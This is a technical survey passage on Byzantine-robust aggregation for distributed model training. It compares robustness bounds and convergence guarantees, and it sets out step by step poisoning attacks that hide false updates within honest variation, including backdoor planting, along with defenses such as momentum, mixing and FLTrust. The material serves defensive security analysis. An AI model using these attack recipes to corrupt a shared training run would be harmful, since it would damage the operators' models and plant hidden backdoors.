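The table gives the best proven coefficient for each rule and its value for the example and for a larger group. Krum here means the adapted version. The results for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues.

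| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | n = 7, f = 1 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.2 | 0.125 |

In the seven-update example, the honest spread is 17.3, so the trimmed mean's coefficient guarantees an error of at most √(1.44 × 17.3), or 5.0. This is less than 8.9, the length of the honest mean, so the output must point within 90 degrees of the honest mean. The median's bound is 10.0 and Krum's is 11.0, so neither bound rules out an output that points the wrong way. The actual errors were much smaller, because these bounds cover the worst possible arrangement of updates.

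**Multi-Krum.** Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works for it. The word "optimal" in their title refers to this measure, not to Multi-Krum. They can only bound κ* for Multi-Krum. With 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, it lies between 0.5 and 2.6, compared with 1.2 to 6.6 for Krum. Because the ranges overlap, the bounds support the common preference for Multi-Krum but don't prove which rule is more robust. Multi-Krum's upper bound is constant while m, the number of updates it averages, is small, and then falls as m grows. When few participants are Byzantine, the fall begins once m exceeds about 17% of n.

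Multi-Krum's upper bound is still three times the trimmed mean's in this case, so an operator who cares only about proven worst-case error would choose the trimmed mean. Bareilles and colleagues also found that the Krum bound Allouah and colleagues had called tight was slightly too high. The exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians are not yet known.

**The number of weights.** None of these coefficients depends on d, the number of weights in the model. In 2018, Yin and colleagues had called the trimmed mean "order-optimal", meaning that its error was within a constant factor of the best possible, apart from logarithms. If each of n participants has N training examples and a share a of them is Byzantine, the error bound is about

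a/√N + 1/√(nN).

The first term is the attackers' contribution and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. The median's bound has an additional 1/N term but holds under weaker assumptions.

This claim of optimality depends on how noise is measured. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the noise is limited in every direction. Under that assumption, the error of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can be √d times the best possible, where d is the number of weights in the model. For a trillion weights, that is a factor of one million.

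The 2022 result is consistent with the coefficients in the table. Those coefficients multiply the total spread, which adds up the noise in all d coordinates, so a large model can have a very large spread even if each coordinate is only slightly noisy. Rules that avoid the factor of √d usually search for unusual directions across all the weights at once, which takes far more computation than sorting each coordinate.

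Decoupled DiLoCo's learners produce almost perpendicular pseudo-gradients, so the spread is very large compared with the mean. If the n − f honest updates are exactly perpendicular and equally long, their spread is n − f − 1 times the squared length of their mean. A rule would then need κ below 1/(n − f − 1) to guarantee an error shorter than the mean. But κ can't be below f/(n − 2f), which is at least as large as 1/(n − f − 1) whenever f is 1 or more. For such updates, (f, κ)-robustness alone therefore can't guarantee that any rule's output points in a useful direction.

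Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbor mixing, a step that runs before the aggregation rule. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the first case of the seven-update example, mixing turns each of the six honest updates into (8, 4), and the median or Krum then returns (8, 4).

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For the median, this improves the bound only if fewer than about 9% of participants are Byzantine, but mixing also helped in experiments with a larger share. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with 17 participants. Four were Byzantine, and the honest ones had very different data. They ran five attacks and recorded the network's best accuracy under each. Under the most damaging attack, mixing raised this figure from 10%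 to 70% for Krum and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean, compared with 98% without an attack.

### What the convergence theorems promise

A small error in each step doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good model. Allouah and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for gradient descent with any (f, κ)-robust rule. They assume that the honest participants' average loss is smooth with constant L, which limits how fast its gradient can change as the weights change. They also assume that heterogeneity is limited, meaning the lasting differences between honest participants' gradients that come from their different data. At any weights, the average squared distance of those gradients from their mean is at most G².

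With a learning rate of 1/L, after T steps the method returns a model at which the average honest gradient satisfies

‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first remains. If all honest participants have the same data, G is zero and training can make the gradient as small as the operator likes. If their data differs, Byzantine participants can pass off false updates as normal variation, and no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G². The trimmed mean achieves this order if n is comfortably larger than 2f, and the other rules in the table do so after mixing.

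The theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the honest participants' loss is flat. A model at such a point may perform poorly or contain a backdoor. The proof covers plain gradient descent on each participant's full dataset, but not AdamW or DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients.

**Noise from small batches.** Participants usually estimate gradients from small batches, so their updates differ even if they share the same data. Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 theorem for Krum allows for this noise, but only if it is small compared with the gradient. With seven participants, one of them Byzantine, the typical length of the noise must be less than 24% of the gradient's length. In the seven-update example, it is roughly half the gradient's length.

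The condition also becomes harder to meet during training, because gradients shrink as the model approaches a flat region while the noise usually remains. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training gets near such a region. Larger batches reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many examples.

Farhadkhani and colleagues criticized this kind of assumption in 2022, writing that the field "arguably rests on fragile foundations". Many proofs required noise that almost vanishes or follows a particular distribution, and real gradients often violate both requirements. They proposed that each participant send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

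mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ.

The noise in different batches partly cancels out in this average. With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the noise in mₜ is only about 23% as large as in a single gradient. Honest updates are therefore closer together, so a false one must be closer to them to pass as honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this method converges under standard assumptions for any f below half of n, if all honest participants draw from the same data. In their image-recognition experiments, momentum alone and a robust rule alone each performed poorly against some attacks, and the combination worked best.

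DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, but only after the aggregation rule has combined the updates. The rule still has to choose among noisy updates, so this momentum doesn't give the same protection.

Allouah and colleagues extended the momentum result to participants with different data. The remaining error is then at most 36κG², and the effect of batch noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This bound holds only on average over the random batches, so a particular run could do worse.

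**Robust aggregation as an inexact gradient.** Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, connect these proofs to an older branch of mathematics, which studies optimization when the computed gradient is slightly wrong. They let the differences between honest participants grow with the gradient, so that the spread is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the honest participants' mean gradient. Inserting this into the definition of (f, κ)-robustness gives

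‖output − g‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖².

The first part is a fixed error, and the second is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The convergence proof needs only these two limits on the error, so it no longer has to mention Byzantine participants. If κB² is less than 1, known results for inexact gradients imply that gradient descent converges to within a fixed distance of the lowest loss. For the best rules, this distance is of the smallest possible order.

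Under this approach, differences between participants' data also lower the share of Byzantine participants a run can tolerate. No algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee if that share exceeds 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B is zero and one quarter when B² is 2.

Gaucher and colleagues use the connection to design methods that need fewer exchanges. In their accelerated method, the number of exchanges grows with the square root of the condition number (a measure of how unevenly the loss curves) instead of with the condition number itself. However, this method tolerates less error. With a condition number of 100, the share of Byzantine participants tolerated in the worst case falls from on the order of 1% to on the order of 0.1%. Another method uses a loss function on the server that resembles the honest participants' average loss, so the server can do more of the work between exchanges.

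They also propose a relative of centered clipping based on the Huber estimator from classical statistics. It treats nearby updates much like an average does and distant ones like the geometric median does. Its coefficient is 2f/(n − 3f), so it needs more than 3f participants. With seven participants, one of them Byzantine, the coefficient is 0.5, about a third of the trimmed mean's proven bound.

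These convergence results require a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction like a bowl. A language model's loss doesn't have that shape, so the reduction in exchanges is unproven for the runs that would benefit most from it. The approach also ignores what each participant sent in earlier steps. Gaucher and colleagues note that when participants send noisy gradients, reaching the smallest possible error requires tracking each participant over time, as momentum does.

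## Attacks that stay within the honest spread

In the seven-update example, Krum rejected a false update that lay far from the others but selected the false update (5, 3), which lay among the honest ones. Every robust rule has some form of this weakness. Honest updates differ because each site trains on different examples, and sometimes on different kinds of data. A rule that uses only one round of updates can't distinguish a false update within this spread from an honest one.

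### How small shifts add up

Suppose the honest values for each of d weights vary independently around their mean with standard deviation σ. The squared deviations add up, so a typical honest update lies about σ√d from the honest mean. An attacker who shifts every value from its mean by z standard deviations produces an update zσ√d away. If σ is 0.001 and the model has a million weights, a shift of one standard deviation changes each value by 0.001 but moves the update a distance of 1. With a trillion weights, the distance is 1,000.

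Distance-based rules don't catch this, because honest updates are about as far from each other as the false update is from them. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², while the squared distance from the false update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². If z is below 1, the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

The false shift does more harm than honest noise of the same length because it can point the same way in every round. Over 100 rounds, random noise adds up to about 10 times its single-round length, but a constant shift adds up to 100 times its single-round length.

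### "A Little Is Enough"

Early defenses assumed that an attacker has to make large changes to do damage. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small ones suffice. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each weight's values from the participants it controls. It doesn't need to see the honest updates.
2. It calculates how many honest participants it needs for a majority. With n participants, f of them corrupted, this is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
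3. It finds the largest z for which that many honest values probably lie beyond μ + zσ.
4. Every corrupted participant sends μ + zσ for every weight.

The false value is then likely to be the median. If 24 of 50 participants are corrupted, the attacker needs two honest values farther out than its own. Baruch and colleagues calculate z = 1.75 using 48 out of all 50 participants (96%), although only 26 are honest. Counting only those 26 gives about 1.43. Their experiments used at most 1.5.

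They trained an image classifier with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows the results when about a fifth of the 51 participants shifted every value by one standard deviation. The drops are relative to the accuracy without an attack, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Rule | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy left, about |
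|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant that keeps the values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift with honest updates, whereas Krum could return a false update unchanged. Accuracy under Krum fell by a third with only 5% of participants corrupted. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because false updates can make up nearly half of the updates its first stage keeps.

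Averaging is still unsafe, since one very large update can determine the result. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule the server uses could have one participant send a huge update, in case the server averages, and use the others for the subtle attack.

Changes within the same small range can also plant a backdoor. In another test, 12 of the 51 participants trained the image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner. This worked on 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to eight percentage points under the robust rules. On handwritten digits, a stronger version of the attack succeeded every time under plain averaging too.

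Baruch and colleagues note that the attacker could control just the participants' communication with the server, rather than the participants themselves. End-to-end authentication would stop that version of the attack, but not an attacker who holds valid keys.

### Inner product manipulation

A small enough descent step lowers the loss only if the update has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between an aggregation rule's output and the honest mean doesn't guarantee a positive inner product.

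In their example for the median, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, with a mean of 0.1. Two Byzantine participants send −4 and −2. The sorted values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. The false values lie far outside the honest range, but the median lies inside it, as guaranteed. Its sign is still opposite to that of the honest mean, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

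The attack works only if the honest values are noisy enough that some have the wrong sign. Xie and colleagues prove that when honest participants outnumber Byzantine ones by one, the attack can reverse the median's average direction if the honest mean for every weight is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest participants. For 13 honest participants, that threshold is 0.29σ. The attack becomes easier during training because gradients shrink relative to the noise.

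An attack on Krum requires smaller false values. Suppose six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine participants all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up its four smallest squared distances to the other values, then returns the value with the lowest score. Each false value scores 0.0244, because its distances to the other two false values are zero. The best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. If the Byzantine participants had sent −10, Krum would have rejected that value.

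Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and a small convolutional network. Against the median, 12 Byzantine participants made training fail by sending a negative multiple of the honest mean. Training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Against Krum, 11 Byzantine participants succeeded with small negative multiples, including the exact reverse of the honest mean, but not with large ones. Both attacks used nearly the largest number of Byzantine participants that the rules are supposed to tolerate, so these tests provide little evidence about a single malicious site.

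Earlier tests had missed the problem because of the attacks they used. According to Xie and colleagues, the original Krum experiments reversed the gradient but also made it very long, which Krum handles well. The median's original tests used mislabeled data, which probably produced false values on both sides of the honest ones.

**A single attacker in low-communication training.** The near-perpendicular pseudo-gradients in Decoupled DiLoCo would make Krum much easier to attack. Suppose seven honest learners send exactly perpendicular updates of length r, with mean m, and an eighth sends −m. The squared distance between any two honest updates is 2r², but from −m to each of them it is only 1.43r². Krum therefore selects −m and moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest mean, while a plain average would still give 0.75m. The attacker would have to know m, for instance by waiting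 for the other updates before sending its own. The sites could prevent this by exchanging hashes of their updates before revealing them.

### Why rules need a memory

Participants leave less room for a false update when they use larger batches or send their momentum instead of a single gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with first showing experimentally, in 2021, that momentum helps against both 2019 attacks.

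Momentum averages out the noise in honest updates but not a constant false shift. With momentum set to 0.9, a shift of one standard deviation in the individual updates therefore equals 4.4 standard deviations of the averaged updates. The attacker can make the shift smaller to stay hidden, but then does less damage.

Momentum also gives the server information about each participant's past. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that a rule without this information can fail however well it combines the gradients from a single round. The result covers every method whose output would not change if the participants' names were shuffled in each round, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. For any such method, there is a simple bowl-shaped loss on which an error at least on the order of aσ²/μ remains after any number of rounds, where a is the share of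 Byzantine participants, σ² is the gradient noise and μ measures how steeply the loss curves.

A simple example shows why. Suppose 100 participants each send a 0 or a 1 in every round.

- **No attack:** all 100 are honest, and each sends a 1 in one round out of ten, at random. The correct average is 0.1.
- **Attack:** 80 honest participants always send 0. The other 20 are Byzantine and together send about ten 1s per round, varying the number as chance would. The correct average is 0.

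A server that doesn't track who sent each value receives practically the same values in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. If it does track senders, it soon detects that 80 participants never send a 1.

Memory helps only if the same participants stay Byzantine. If a different group could be Byzantine in each round, the same lower bound would apply to methods with memory too. The server must also know who sent each update, so each site needs its own key.

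*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* also tests momentum as a remedy. In the main experiments, 25 participants trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Five were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in the inner product attack. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Combined with centered clipping, it brought accuracy under both 2019 attacks close to what it was without an attack.

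DiLoCo sites would find this form of momentum harder to use. In the running example, a setting of 0.9 would average pseudo-gradients over roughly ten rounds, or 14 hours, and the shared weights would change considerably in that time.

Attackers can also adapt to centered clipping, which starts from the previous round's result, because they usually know that result. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) uses it to redesign both 2019 attacks to get past the clipping. To reduce the noise further, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice and proves that this can roughly halve the variance left after ordinary momentum. Halving the variance leaves about 71% of the standard deviation, so the attacker's range shrinks but doesn't disappear.

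### When honest sites have different data

Averaging over time removes random noise but not lasting differences between sites. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack called mimic that exploits these differences by having every Byzantine participant copy the same honest one. Each false update is identical to a genuine one, so no test of the update itself can expose it. The copies give one participant's data too much influence and can make the aggregation rule give too little weight to everyone else's.

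They also propose a defense, bucketing, which randomly groups the updates, averages each group and gives the averages to the robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but can double the share of inputs that contain a false update.

The table shows accuracy in percent for small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The test without an attack had 20 participants, and the others had 25 each, five of them Byzantine.

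| Rule | No attack, different data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, different data | Mimic, different data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Even without an attack, Krum and both medians did much worse than the plain average. In that test some digits were much rarer than others, and these rules mostly ignored the rare ones. Larger batches would not have helped, because the participants' data would still have differed.

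If the noise is lopsided, a median can also be wrong when all participants draw from the same data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives an example in which the mean is 1.5 but the median is 1.26, however many participants there are. It advises caution with language tasks, where such noise is common.

Nearest neighbor mixing addresses the same problem as bucketing by averaging each update with its closest neighbors before the aggregation rule runs. Allouah and colleagues argue that random buckets weaken the worst-case guarantee, because an unlucky grouping can spread the false updates across many buckets. They prove that mixing, which is deterministic, cuts the variance between honest inputs to the order of f/n of its original value.

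No aggregation rule can remove all the harm. A site that sends an unusual update may be malicious, or it may hold data that no other site has. The server should ignore the update in the first case and use it in the second, but it can't determine which case applies from the updates alone. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a proof of the (f/n)G² limit given in the previous section, an error floor that more training doesn't lower.

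They also found an exception when the honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same weights. The differences between them then disappear as training approaches that point, and false updates begin to stand out. This requires a model large enough to fit every participant's data at once. That condition is doubtful in pre-training, where a language model sees far more text than it can fit exactly.

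A company can lower the floor more directly by shuffling its training data across its sites, so that the sites' gradients differ mainly by chance. Sites that can't pool their data, like the three nuclear weapons laboratories, can't do this.

### Gradient skew

Differences in data can also make the honest updates lopsided. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 100 participants whose data differed. Many honest updates formed a dense cluster to one side of the overall honest mean. Their attack, STRIKE, hides false updates in that cluster:

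1. The attacker computes the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest updates. The cluster usually lies on the median's side of the mean.
2. It selects the n − 2f honest updates that lie farthest in that direction.
3. It places its f false updates near the average of this cluster but farther from the overall mean. In the basic version, no false update is farther from any member of the cluster than the most distant pair of members are from each other.

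The honest updates in the cluster and the false updates together number n − f, the number of honest updates the rule assumes, so the remaining f honest updates look like the outliers. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness makes this worse, because it requires the output to lie close to the mean of any tight group of n − f updates. Nearest neighbor mixing might not help either, since a cluster member's nearest neighbors would mostly be other members and false updates.

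On CIFAR-10, STRIKE did more damage than six other attacks against all seven defenses tested, but often by a small margin. With the median as the defense, accuracy was 48.3% under STRIKE and 49.2% under the next most harmful attack. With centered clipping, the figures were 50.7% and 51.0%. The gap was much larger for Multi-Krum on images from ImageNet, at 27.2% and 52.7%. The attacker knew every honest update, which a single malicious site might not. But the participants trained locally for several passes over their data before sending an update, so in that respect the test is closer to DiLoCo than training with an exchange at every step is.

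### Results from 2026

Recent work extends these defenses to optimizers and loss functions closer to those of modern language models. The usual convergence proofs assume that one smoothness constant, L, holds everywhere, but in deep learning the local value often seems to grow with the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with roughly L₀ plus L₁ times the gradient's length. In its method, participants send momentum vectors, and the server combines them using a robust rule, then takes a step of set length, however long the combined vector is.

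They prove that the gradient's length falls in proportion to 1/K^(1/4) over K steps, down to a floor of 4κζ. ζ measures the differences between honest participants' gradients, and κ is a robustness coefficient like the one in the previous section but for unsquared distances. Halving the excess over the floor takes 16 times as many steps.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network of about 109,000 parameters and 20 participants, three of them Byzantine. They also trained a small GPT model on text. They report that the method withstood attacks, including "A Little Is Enough" with z = 1, better than momentum methods without the fixed step length. However, their version of mimic sends −2 times the honest average after 50 honest steps, which is easier to recognize than an exact copy of an honest update.

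**Byzantine-robust Muon.** The Muon optimizer, which has performed well on large language models, treats a layer's momentum as a matrix and replaces it with a nearby matrix that has equal strength in every direction. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) applies this replacement after a robust rule has combined the participants' momentum. An attacker then can't make a step much larger, but can still influence its direction. The paper's convergence bound still has an error floor when honest participants' data differs.

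Malinovsky and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-10 under five attacks, and a 38-million-parameter language model on short children's stories under four. Under attack, Muon gave higher accuracy on the images and lower perplexity on the stories than ordinary or normalized gradient descent. On the stories, it also gave lower perplexity than a tuned AdamW. The proof does not fully cover these runs because the software approximates Muon's matrix calculation in five steps, which they note does not by itself ensure the accuracy the proof requires.

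Even this language model is about 26,000 times smaller than the one in the running example. Many of the experiments also made honest gradients vary more, by using small batches or by giving each participant only a few kinds of images. If a company shuffled its data and averaged thousands of replicas within each site, an attacker could change much less at each step while staying within the honest spread. DiLoCo would partly offset this because its pseudo-gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another.

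## Robust aggregation with only a few sites

Most experiments on robust aggregation use between 17 and 100 participants, but a run across data centers may have only two to five sites. With so few, adding or removing one site changes which rules work at all and how much damage one Byzantine site can do.

### Two sites cannot settle a dispute

Suppose two sites send 0 and 1 for the same weight, and one of them is Byzantine. The right answer is the honest site's value, but the aggregation rule receives the same two numbers whichever site is Byzantine, so it can't be right in both cases. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to prove that an (f, κ)-robust rule needs more than 2f participants. The median doesn't help, because with two numbers it is the average, which a Byzantine site can move as far as it likes.

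A disagreement between two sites doesn't show that something is wrong, since honest sites that train on different text send different updates. If both sites processed the same batch with software that gives identical results, a mismatch would reveal a fault, but not which site caused it.

### Three, four and five sites

A rule's breakdown point is the largest share of inputs that can take any value without moving the result arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is one half only for large samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) gives 1/3 for three inputs, 1/4 for four and 2/5 for five. The median therefore tolerates one bad site out of three or four, and two out of five. Adding a fourth site reduces the harm from one bad site but doesn't let the run survive a second.

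With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest value for each weight. This leaves the middle value at three sites and the middle two at four, so averaging what remains gives the median. With five sites the two rules differ, because the trimmed mean averages the middle three values and the median takes only the middle one.

The original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants, or five for f = 1. It scores each update by the sum of its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to other updates. With three sites, that sum has no terms, so every update scores zero. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favor of the lowest-numbered participant, so a Byzantine site with the lowest number would be selected every round. With four sites, each score consists of one distance, and the two closest updates always tie for the lowest score. Five sites satisfy the proof's condition on n, but the proof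 also requires the noise in honest updates to stay below 24% of the gradient's length, the same limit as for seven sites.

Farhadkhani et al. and Allouah et al. proved guarantees for Krum variants whenever f is less than half of n, so these variants work with as few as three sites, but they are a poor choice for three. Suppose the honest sites send 0 and 1 and the Byzantine site sends 1.99. The closest pair is 1 and 1.99, so Allouah et al.'s version may return 1.99. The median returns 1. The honest mean is 0.5, so 1.99 is about three times as far from it as the median is.

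These thresholds apply to the updates that arrive, so an attacker who controls one of three sites and can block another leaves only one honest update and one malicious one. The effect depends on how the software treats the missing update. Blanchard and colleagues replace it with zero. The median then lies between zero and the remaining honest value, so the attacker can stall training but can't reverse it. If the software leaves the missing site out instead, the median becomes the average of the two remaining updates, and the attacker controls the result.

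### How much error one site can still cause

A Byzantine site can do some harm even under a rule that tolerates it. If f of n sites are Byzantine, the robustness coefficient κ is at least f/(n − 2f). With one Byzantine site, this lower limit is 1/5 for seven sites and 1 for three, so with three sites the squared error can be as large as the honest updates' spread under any rule. Bareilles and colleagues give the same lower limit for their own coefficient, κ*.

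The published upper bounds for the trimmed mean are far higher, at 12 for three sites and 4.5 for four. For f = 1, a short calculation gives its exact coefficient:

1. Raising the false value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the error is largest when the false value is extremely low or extremely high.
2. Suppose it is extremely low. The rule drops it, together with the highest honest value. Measure every value from the honest mean and call the highest one e. The other n − 2 honest values add up to −e, so the rule returns −e/(n − 2).
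3. The spread is smallest when those n − 2 values are equal, and is then e²/(n − 2).
4. Dividing the squared error, e²/(n − 2)², by that spread gives κ = 1/(n − 2).

With one Byzantine site, the trimmed mean's worst-case coefficient equals the lower limit, so no rule has a better one. The calculation covers one weight, but Allouah and colleagues show that a rule applied to each weight separately has the same coefficient for the whole update.

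| Sites, one Byzantine | Lower limit on κ | Largest error, relative to the honest sites' typical distance from their mean | Average push from a site that always sends very low values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1/2 | 71% | 0.42σ |
| 5 | 1/3 | 58% | 0.34σ |
| 10 | 1/8 | 35% | 0.19σ |

The last column is for the trimmed mean and assumes that the honest values for a weight are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The Byzantine site can carry out this attack without knowing the other updates. The trimmed mean always discards the Byzantine site's value, but it also discards the highest honest value, which lowers the result.

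With four sites, the push reverses a weight's average movement if the honest mean is smaller than 0.42σ. The random error in the average of three honest sites is larger, at 0.58σ, but unlike the push, it changes direction from round to round. Limiting each update's length would weaken the push by restricting how low the false values could be. Using ten sites would cut the push by more than half, but few companies could split a run that way just to improve an aggregation rule.

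### The price when nobody attacks

A robust rule also discards some of the honest sites' work in every round without an attack. For normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the median of three values has a variance of 1 − √3/π, or 0.449, and their mean has a variance of 0.333. Park and colleagues define relative efficiency as the mean's variance divided by the median's, here 74%, so the median loses about a quarter of the data's statistical value.

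| Sites | Variance of the mean | Variance of the median | Variance of the trimmed mean | Sites' worth of data the trimmed mean keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.287 | 0.227 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.105 | 9.5 |

An operator with three sites gets little from the third one except protection, because averaging two sites would give a variance of 0.5. In the four-site running example, the trimmed mean wastes about two-thirds of one site's work, which would be the output of about 16,000 accelerators if each site had 25,000.

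The loss matters most when updates are noisy. If the sites use batches so large that noise hardly affects training, a somewhat noisier average slows it only slightly. The figures also depend on the normal distribution. If extreme values are more common, the median can be more accurate than the mean.

With five or more sites, the trimmed mean is the better choice for f = 1. Its statistical efficiency is 88% at five sites and 95% at ten, compared with 70% and 72% for the median. For very large samples, the median's efficiency falls to 2/π, or about 63.7%, a limit that *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) also derives.

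### Counting replicas instead of sites

Each site holds many replicas, so an operator might count replicas as the participants instead of sites. Four sites with 1,000 replicas each would give n = 4,000, far more than in most experiments. If ten replicas had faulty chips, the lower limit on κ would be 10/3,980, or about 0.0025. Counting replicas works well against hardware errors because faulty chips mostly fail independently.

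Aggregating over individual replicas instead of sites fails if an attacker controls a whole site. All 1,000 of that site's replicas can then send false updates, and the lower limit becomes 1,000/(4,000 − 2,000), or 1/2, the same as for one site out of four. If the operator had set f, the number of false updates the rule is meant to tolerate, to 10, the rule would give no guarantee. An attacker who controls two sites has half the replicas, which no rule can tolerate.

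Counting replicas instead of sites can make an attack by a whole site more harmful. One replica's update is much noisier than the average of 1,000, and that noise can conceal false updates. Suppose the operator uses the trimmed mean with f set to 1,000, and all the replicas at the attacker's site send very low values. The rule drops these along with the 1,000 highest honest values, which lowers the result by 0.55 times the standard deviation of a single replica. If each site averaged its replicas first and the rule combined the four averages, the attack would lower the result by only 0.013 times that standard deviation, about 40 times less.

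A compromised gateway or a malicious package in the software image can make a whole site fail at once. Separate keys for each replica help little against such a package, because the altered software uses the genuine keys.

The two kinds of failure need different steps. Each site could combine its replicas with a trimmed mean that drops only a few values at each end, which removes the values from faulty chips with almost no loss of statistical efficiency. The sites could then combine their four results with a second trimmed mean.

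Taking medians at both levels would be much more wasteful. According to *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, each further level of medians multiplies the efficiency by another 2/π when every group is large. With thousands of replicas at each of four sites, medians at both levels would have an efficiency of about 53%.

In a DiLoCo run, the replicas at a site usually average their gradients at every local step, so they all reach the same weights and have no separate pseudo-gradients to compare. The first trimmed mean would therefore have to run inside the site at every local step.

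### Rules that use a trusted reference

A rule can do without an honest majority if it has something else to trust. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, clean set of training examples, called the root dataset. In each round, the method works as follows:

1. The server trains on the root dataset and obtains its own update, g₀.
2. It gives each participant's update gᵢ a trust score, the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
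3. It rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

This resolves the disagreement between two sites if the reference is sound. When one sends g and the other −g, the second gets a score of zero. Rescaling also prevents a site from dominating by sending an update with a very large norm. The rule doesn't use the amount of data each site claims to have processed, so a site couldn't gain weight by reporting a false token count, as it could in Decoupled DiLoCo.

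Cao and colleagues tested five image datasets and one smartphone dataset of human activity. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40% to 60% of participants malicious, the models were as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack. On one set of handwritten digits, the error rate stayed at 4% even when 60% of participants colluded in an attack designed for this rule. By comparison, an attack raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

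FLTrust assumes that the attacker doesn't control the server and that the root dataset resembles the training data. The second assumption is easier to meet for a developer that already owns clean data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) used FLTrust while fine-tuning an image classifier and kept 1,000 clean images from an earlier training stage as the root dataset. If every participant's score was zero, the server applied its own update instead.

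In that experiment, the server computed the reference with the same local training procedure as the participants. This took little compute because the procedure trained only a small final part of the model. In the four-site example under DiLoCo, computing the reference this way would take 500 steps on trusted machines that can hold a trillion parameters. Those machines would amount to a smaller fifth site, and the run would be only as secure as they are.

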